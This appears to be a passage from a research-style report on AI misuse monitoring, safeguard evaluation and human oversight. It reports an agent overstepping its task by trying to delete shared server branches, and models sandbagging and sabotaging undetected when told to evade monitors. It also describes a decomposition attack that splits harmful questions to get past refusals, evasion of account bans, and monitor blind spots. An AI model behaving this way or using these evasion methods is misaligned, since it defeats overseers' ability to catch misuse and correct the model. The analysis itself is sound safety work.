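A reviewer may be able to dismiss a student's chemistry question in five minutes, but working out who is behind a weapons project takes longer. If each of the 90 remaining correct flags took three hours to investigate, the work would take 270 hours and the company would need another 34 people. If the 90 flags came from nine accounts, and each account took three hours, the work would take only 27 hours. Grouping flags by account therefore saves a lot of work and also strengthens the evidence.

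An AI can also read the exchanges that no filter flagged, which is necessary for finding harmful projects made up of harmless-looking pieces. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that rate, covering ten million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day. Having people read them instead, at five minutes each, would take a staff of more than 100,000.

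### Testing defences that remember earlier requests

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measures how much a memory of earlier requests helps against misuse. The benchmark needed questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses to answer, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split the task up. The researchers had a model write 4,800 harmful questions and kept those where three capable models agreed on the answer, a model with safety training refused to help, and weak models usually failed. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

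In the attack, a small model without safeguards broke each question into harmless-looking parts, asked a strong model each part and combined the replies into an answer. With GPT-5 as the strong model, this answered 50.6% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for asking directly and 18.7% for the best jailbreak tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did. Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks where the model's refusals were strongest.

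The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the right answers. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the GPT-5 result is about 14 percentage points. But chance can't explain a gap of more than 30 points between splitting and the best jailbreak.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise the attack. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, judging one request at a time, reached 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks after similar training.

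The defence with memory kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from a history of as many as 400, and had a model judge them together. Adding memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. Memory apparently helps much more when the model is good at recognising how the requests are related.

An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and innocent users followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users would catch only about 21% of attackers. With an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6%. On a service with a million innocent users, either detector would wrongly flag 10,000 people, so the defence is useful mainly for deciding whose activity to examine first.

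The test's innocent users were also asking for pieces of difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity, which made them harder to tell from attackers than most real users, who never ask about such subjects. In other ways the test was easier than real use. The detector had trained on examples of the same attack, and it could trace all of a user's requests to one identity, which a real developer can't do if the user has several accounts. Even so, false alarms rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's activity.

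### The life-science cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that the company considered potentially dangerous.

| Subject | What Anthropic saw | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for research to alter how the virus spreads and evades immunity, planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
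| Bird flu | Several weeks of planning and analysis for experiments on adaptation to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, written in about an hour | Let it through |
| Venoms | A catalogue of molecules, and software to optimise them for pain relief and other effects | Let most of it through |
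| Toxins | Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

The chikungunya case best shows what monitoring adds. The filter had already blocked the application, but the combination of the subject and the military institute led Anthropic to investigate further. The investigation found information that wasn't in the blocked text: a platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, disguised their location, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

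The investigation didn't establish what the researchers intended. The same work on chikungunya could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and learning how orthopoxviruses evade the immune system is useful for both weakening and strengthening them. Anthropic describes the researchers as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. The headline of the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is stronger than the evidence, even with the word "possible". The article explains that the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

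There were suspicious signs. The researcher in the toxin case told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, and the bird flu researcher used an automatically generated username with a privacy-focused email provider. But a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for innocent research. That could explain the bird flu researcher's username and email provider more easily than the vague progress reports.

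Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported countries. This was sensible, because Anthropic could prove the users' locations but not their intentions. A ban on a biology researcher therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic found biological misuse.

The bans did not end the activity. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days by using new identities, and the research continued with Claude's help in editing. Anthropic also reports that it recently examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the five cases it chose to describe are not typical.

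### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Guru and colleagues applied their risk score to 832 accounts banned over one year, leaving out bans with too little detail to classify the attack techniques. Of these users, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

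The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. An espionage campaign with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Its operators stood out because they had Claude carry out a long chain of steps with little human help. This supports using monitors that read whole sequences of actions, since a list of techniques would not have distinguished this campaign from the others.

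The share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting sophisticated attackers, the share would rise even if the attackers hadn't changed.

Every account in the study had been banned, so these data can't show how well the score separates attackers from legitimate users. Authorised penetration testers also move between machines inside networks, so an evaluator would want to know how many of them score above 56.

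### Why case reports can't give a miss rate

Between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). The miss rate can't be calculated from these published cases, because it also depends on how many networks nobody found. OpenAI would have missed about a fifth of the networks if there were 50 in total, and about nine-tenths if there were 400.

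The cases that investigators find are probably not typical. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of malware accounts to Russian-speaking criminals after seeing them post evidence of their activities on Telegram. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to stay hidden. More careful groups would leave fewer traces. Publication is also selective, since Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

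For the same reason, Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative goes beyond the evidence when he concludes from Anthropic's report that the risks "remain manageable". The report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. That could mean the stronger filters worked, attackers stayed with models they already knew, or Anthropic's investigators missed some misuse. Fable 5 was also publicly available for only about two months of the period covered.

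Random sampling can be used to estimate a miss rate only for common kinds of misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read 100,000 to find one on average. Tamkin and colleagues grouped a random sample of conversations and compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group with how concerning a model rated it. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although the usage rules forbade such translations. This comparison identifies weak spots in the classifiers, but it uses the model's judgment as the standard, so it would not detect misuse that both miss.

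Outside tips are a better source for rare cases. If other companies report 20 operations to a developer in a year, and its own monitor had already flagged eight of them, the monitor missed 60%. The true miss rate may be higher, since the operations that outsiders notice are probably more visible than most. A developer could also have red-teamers run harmful projects from ordinary accounts, without warning the reviewers, and count how many the reviewers find. That would give a real miss rate, though only for attackers who behave like the red-teamers.

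### The cost in privacy

To monitor across conversations, a developer has to keep them and know who wrote them. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio removes identifying details when Anthropic uses it for research or to study overall use. Tamkin and colleagues report that for safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the rule that discards small groups and the check that removes groups containing private information. It can also trace the results to individual accounts, which it needs to do to ban them. But users who have heard that Clio preserves privacy may not realise that the strongest protections don't apply to these investigations.

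In response, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results and applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations. Having an AI read the exchanges first also offers some protection, because people then read fewer harmless ones. In the staffing example, they would read about 100 harmless exchanges a day instead of 5,000, although a machine may have read all ten million.

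Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic won't retain their data, and Clio excludes these customers. A hospital may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but the chikungunya platform used a service without data retention to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its strongest biology models requires both some data retention and checks on users' identities. This is why it has the 30-day rule for Fable 5. For businesses that object, it plans a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

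A 30-day retention period may be too short to find the projects this monitoring is meant to detect. The bird flu researcher worked with Claude for several weeks, and a weapons programme could take years. If a developer deleted everything after 30 days, it would never hold two revealing requests at the same time from a project that made one every two months. Keeping short summaries for longer would help, but it would also create a lasting record of what innocent people had asked.

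Investigators may read data from people who are not Anthropic's customers. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, an engineer at a state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic without any way of knowing it.

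## Testing whether AI assistance improves human oversight

When a developer monitors accounts for misuse, a person usually reads an AI's report and decides what to do. The report saves the reviewer a lot of reading, but it doesn't necessarily improve the reviewer's decisions. A persuasive but mistaken report could lead a careful reviewer to ban an innocent chemist. The same problem arises whenever people use AI help to judge what an AI system has written or done.

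### The person, the AI and the two together

To test whether AI assistance improves human oversight, an experimenter needs cases with known answers and must measure how well people do on them alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Showing that people do better with AI help than without it is not enough, because the AI alone may do better still, in which case human involvement adds mistakes.

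One way to combine AI and human judgment is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. In an invented example, the AI is confident about 70% of cases and gets 95% of those right. It gets only 65% of the rest right, while a person gets 80% right in both groups.

| Who decides | Cases where the AI is sure | Cases where it is unsure | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
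| The AI | 95% | 65% | 86% |
| The person | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The AI if sure, otherwise the person | 95% | 80% | 90.5% |

The last figure is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%. The person is less accurate than the AI overall but still improves the result while reviewing only 30% of the cases.

This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and the person does better than the AI on the unsure cases. Those cases may be hard for everybody, and if the person also gets only 65% of them right, the gain disappears. It also disappears if the person sees the AI's answers and copies them even when they are wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, leaving little point in having the rater.

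Accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. In the earlier example of ten million exchanges, a reviewer who called everything harmless would be right 99.999% of the time, so a test of misuse reviewers needs to measure both how often they miss harmful exchanges and how often they flag harmless ones. The main experiments so far have studied tasks other than misuse review, so they are better evidence about how people use AI help than about how many attackers a reviewer would catch.

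### Finding bugs with CriticGPT

OpenAI ran an early test with realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To get cases with known answers, they paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language then reviewed the code, either alone or starting from a critique drafted by CriticGPT, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Contractors also rated the finished critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

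CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors working alone. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for hidden bugs, and 63% of the time for errors ChatGPT had made on its own.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors without it, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often removed the model's comments and less often added new ones, so the joint critiques contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques written by people alone.

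Whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone therefore depends on how harmful false claims are. In misuse review, a false claim can lead to an innocent user losing their account, so a person who only weeds out false claims is still useful.

Both sets of bugs favoured human reviewers over AI. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each hidden bug in at least one of three tries, which made these bugs harder for an AI. Human reviewers had already caught the naturally occurring bugs, so those were easier for people. CriticGPT still did better on both sets, so the selection of bugs can't easily explain its lead.

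Another of the paper's comparisons is weaker. The team took answers that a contractor had rated flawless, picked those in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and showed them to people together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the people agreed that there was a serious problem. When contractors rated flawless answers again without a critique, the figure was 6%. But the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the people judging them had just read an argument against them, so the difference reflects selection and persuasion as well as better detection.

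The code samples were also short, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the samples don't represent the work of future agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. An agent's mistakes can be spread over many files.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this by combining AI assistance with routing based on the AI's confidence. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each labelled by skilled raters as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict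 as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

Then 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among each sentence's raters 80.6%, and the AI alone 87.7%.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. It got 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct sentences. The gain is smaller than in the invented example because the AI's confidence was low less often and people also did worse on these sentences than on the rest.

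Jain and colleagues next gave nine groups of raters different kinds of AI help and a tenth group none. The table shows results for the 280 uncertain sentences, with exact figures where the paper states them.

| Help shown to the rater | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
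| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Verdict only | Better than without help | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% correct | Worse |
| All of this plus confidence | 84% correct | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest help raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, so it didn't clearly raise accuracy overall. Repeated warnings that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this harm. Only quoted evidence without a verdict, which left raters to draw their own conclusions, improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The two opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, but possibly only because raters ignored such a long text.

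Quoted evidence raised average accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The paper's separate figures for unaided raters imply a starting average of about 67%, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain. The statistical evidence is also modest. The p-value was 0.023, but quoted evidence was one of nine kinds of help tested. If none of them made any difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low.

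The best-known result is that routing and quoted evidence together reached 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than routing to unaided raters. That gap probably overstates what the evidence contributed, because the aided raters worked later and earlier participants could join again, so many had probably had practice. In a third round, the more practised raters reached 90.3% with routing and no assistance, although fewer people rated each sentence. By then, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

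In that round, quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Misuse reviewers work every day, so they are probably more like these raters than like the beginners. A developer that tests a review tool on new staff could therefore adopt one that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

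Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. This is a minor weakness, since a range of thresholds gave better results than the AI alone. A more lasting problem is that as AI systems overtake experts, it becomes harder to find anyone who can establish the right answers.

### When an AI approves an agent's actions

A person can put off checking a sentence, but an agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. By default, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and tend to stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

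Auto mode protects users from an agent that does more than they wanted. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, so it is not designed to stop a user who wants the agent to attack somebody. But a developer testing a misuse monitor faces the same measurement problems.

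Fixed rules first let through actions that seem low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the rest. It makes a quick decision with instructions to block when in doubt, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the whole classifier:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
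|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so it probably reflects nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

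In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall.

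A blocked agent can also try again. If it makes three dangerous attempts in a row and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. Auto mode stops the agent and calls in a person after three consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, but one of the attempts may already have succeeded by then. The 43% estimate is better suited to an agent that is set on causing harm, because most overeager agents will presumably take a safer route when instructed to after a block.

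Anthropic's figures don't compare auto mode with human reviewers. The company says that auto mode is a large improvement on running an agent with no checks and "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval. But few people approve hundreds of commands carefully, and we don't know how many dangerous ones they let through. We can't work this out from the 93% acceptance rate, because most requests were probably safe and users were right to accept them. We can't use the 52 cases either, because people had caught all of them, either when an employee refused the action or when somebody flagged it afterward.

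A fairer test would mix known dangerous actions into users' ordinary permission requests and compare how many are missed by users alone, by the classifier alone, and by users who see the classifier's warnings. The DeepMind results are a reason to include the last group, since users might stop checking requests that come without a warning.

A shortage of known cases affects other monitors too. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported how often an AI monitor had detected AI models cheating in its tests. The institute had checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

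### One monitor, very different miss rates

A stress test of auto mode found far more misses than Anthropic did. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of the test, describes 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cancelling a process or restarting a service. The scenarios varied how precisely the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment was. Of 142 actions that auto mode should have blocked, it let through 115, or 81%. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions.

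The published percentages imply that the fixed rules let through 51 of the 115 missed actions before the classifier could check them. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 dangerous actions it did see. Even with a perfect classifier, auto mode would have had a miss rate of about 36% in this test because of the actions that bypassed the classifier, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal those misses.

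The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible, as BestHub notes, because the two tests used different actions. The scenarios behind the 81% concentrated on unclear permission, which the classifier handles worst. They also covered only four jobs, and another Claude model did the first round of labelling, which people then checked. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users would experience, but the test does identify requests for which auto mode offers little protection.

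The choice of test cases matters just as much when the agent is deliberately trying to cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how testers generate artificial attacks.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But this figure, like any flag rate, doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

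### Reading the agent's reasoning

The auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the text the agent writes to explain itself. Anthropic removes this text so that the agent can't mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. In the company's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions. This resembles DeepMind's finding that people judged better when they saw the evidence without the AI's argument.

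Other monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text can reveal a harmful plan several steps before the first harmful action, which is especially valuable when an agent works for hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour (acting against the wishes of its users or developer) whenever outside customers run the model with tools, even though this takes significant compute. Inside the company, monitors review the whole record of an agent's work, including its chain of thought.

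Chain-of-thought monitoring only helps if the model writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In March 2026, gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had difficulty deliberately changing its reasoning text, and that OpenAI found this encouraging. This difficulty makes it harder for a model to keep a plan out of that text.

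Six months later, OpenAI released Astra. Its score for controlling its own chain of thought was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

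OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring about models with aims of their own, but less so about misuse, because a malicious user can give the model the same instruction. However, a misuse monitor can also read the user's requests, so it probably depends less on the chain of thought than a monitor that looks for hidden aims.

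A drop in monitorability also makes the monitor's statistics harder to interpret. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 of those cases, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra would have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still caught 80% of cases, but 100 times, as often as Sol, if it caught only 40%. Other OpenAI tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but the flag counts can't confirm this without a new estimate of the monitor's miss rate.

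### Whether oversight will get harder

Four months before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a forecast based on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. The report concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace what is lost.

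The Institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things overseers can examine: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages agents send each other. The report identifies more than twenty ways these could become less useful. For example, a model that recognises a test can behave better during it, and some frontier models are already getting better at this.

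The interviewed experts disagreed about how far this will go, including whether developers will move to designs that let a model reason in its internal state instead of in text. The Institute says such a move would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. Forkast reports that Astra already uses a technique of this kind, called recurrent depth, and links it to the less legible reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention the technique, so Forkast's explanation needs confirmation. If Forkast is right, a design of the kind the experts were debating in May was in a released product by September.

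The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor, the report's lead author, summarises its view that this provides a minimum level of protection, because it works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Deleting a company's backups is incriminating in most circumstances, but looking for a flaw in a program is not. Action monitors are therefore weakest on dual-use work, which is also the hardest for misuse filters.

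In an interview, Taylor gave the fairly relaxed personal view that, at present, people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. The Institute has since added measurements from its own tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the Institute expected.

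### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

In auto mode, a Claude model checks the work of another Claude model. Models from one developer share much of their training, so they may make the same errors. If an agent treats "clean up" as permission to delete shared files, a monitor from the same family, given the same message, is more likely than an unrelated model to approve the deletion. The monitor's miss rate would then be highest on the mistakes the agent actually makes.

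Anthropic's results fit this explanation, since the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions from real sessions but only 5.7% of artificial ones. But the artificial cases all involved sending data to places it shouldn't go, which may be easier to recognise. One test would be to give the same 52 real cases to an equally capable model from another developer. If that model catches most of the nine or so cases Claude missed, but misses others, shared blind spots are the likelier explanation.

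Using another developer's model as the monitor has disadvantages. It may be less capable than the agent and fail to follow what the agent is doing. The company may also have to send its customers' data to a competitor. In an invented example, a monitor from the agent's own model family misses 10% of ordinary dangerous actions, but 60% of those that result from a misreading the two models share. A weaker, independent monitor misses 20% of both kinds, so it misses fewer dangerous actions overall if more than a fifth of them result from shared misreadings.

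| Share of dangerous actions caused by shared misreadings | Missed by the same-family monitor | Missed by the independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 20% |

The better choice depends on how common shared misreadings are, and that is largely unknown. Taylor lists the question of which monitoring methods tend to fail together among the research he would most like to see. (Whether the layers of a misuse filter fail together is a related question for the next section.)

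Two monitors can also be independent because they examine different evidence. Anthropic points out that a model's actions can reveal misbehavior even when it hides its reasoning, and that its reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. A chain-of-thought monitor and the auto mode classifier would therefore complement each other even if both were Claude models. But examining different evidence wouldn't help if both misunderstood what users mean by "clean up".

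Training can destroy this kind of independence. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds something suspicious in its reasoning, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. According to Taylor's summary, *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training so that these remain a separate check. The drawback is that developers give up a convenient way of correcting the model.

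People are another independent check, at least until they see the AI's verdict. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters were right about 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse on these sentences because they adopted some of its mistakes. Earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite, suggests that people rely less on a mistaken AI if they have to make an initial decision before they see its advice. A developer could therefore hide the harm rating in an account report until the reviewer has read the evidence and recorded a first opinion. This would take the reviewer longer, and the developer could test whether it improves decisions by using accounts with known answers.

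## Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

A developer about to release a model may have a miss rate for its filter, a false-refusal rate for biologists, several thousand hours of red-teaming and a rough estimate of how many attackers its reviewers catch. These figures are in different units, so the developer can't just add them up to decide whether to release the model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind plans to justify its releases with safety cases, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds. The developer only has to show that the model can't do anything dangerous or, if it can, that the safeguards make it safe enough.

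Clymer and colleagues worked out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer, who claims that the safeguarded model doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold. To keep the problem manageable, the argument covers one route to harm and one type of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

### From red-teaming hours to risk

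Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to causing harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, because each further answer takes almost no extra time once the jailbreak is found.

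The developer tests account bans separately, since banning the red-teamers would interrupt their search. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

The resulting delay goes into a model of uplift. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance that an attacker who works for time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. Then

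expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this for a world without the model and for one with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. To get *p*(*t*) for the safeguarded model, it starts with the unprotected one. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and getting them past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days. So

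*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker gets equally far, but later, and some give up first. In this invented example, the safeguards double the time that everything takes:

| Attackers give up after | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with it unprotected | Success with it safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
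| 2 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.55% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

With 20 attempts a year and 100 deaths per success, the expected deaths per year are 11 without the model, 74 with the unprotected model and 22 with the safeguarded one. The uplift is therefore 63 deaths a year without safeguards and 11 with them. If the threshold is 15 deaths a year, the developer can release the safeguarded model.

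But if there are 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the uplift with safeguards is 16.5 and the developer can't release the model, although no test result has changed. Of the seven inputs, only the evasion time *E* comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI. They also use capability tests to help estimate *Q* and the unprotected model's success curve.

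Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely measure uplift in studies with people. Such studies, run on safe substitute tasks, could replace some of the guesses about success rates, but they can't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

A developer doesn't always need the full risk calculation. If getting past the safeguards clearly takes longer than the AI model's help would save, a novice gains nothing from trying. The calculation matters when the answer is less clear, but in those cases the guesses it relies on can change the result.

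### What triggers action

The threshold is a choice about how much harm to accept. The hypothetical developer expresses it as a number, but real developers mostly use words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company use judgment about imperfect tests, but it also lets the company decide what the results mean after seeing them.

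In the example, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps red-teaming afterward. If the risk forecast for the coming month approaches the threshold, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within that month.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which the safeguards fail completely overnight. Risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still need time to do the work. That result depends on the same guessed inputs as the rest of the analysis, and on the harm being slow. An attacker with a working exploit may need only days, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. The method therefore suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks, unlike the jailbreak severity scales, which suit cyberattacks better.

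### The weakest premises

Several claims in the example are supported only by "expert assessment", including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions and estimates are cautious. Clymer and colleagues admit that the uplift model is a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Making every guess more pessimistic would help, but they warn that it could also raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

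The restriction to novices leaves out many of the people in Anthropic's case reports, such as state-linked hackers and working scientists. A ban may also do little to slow an organised group. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days.

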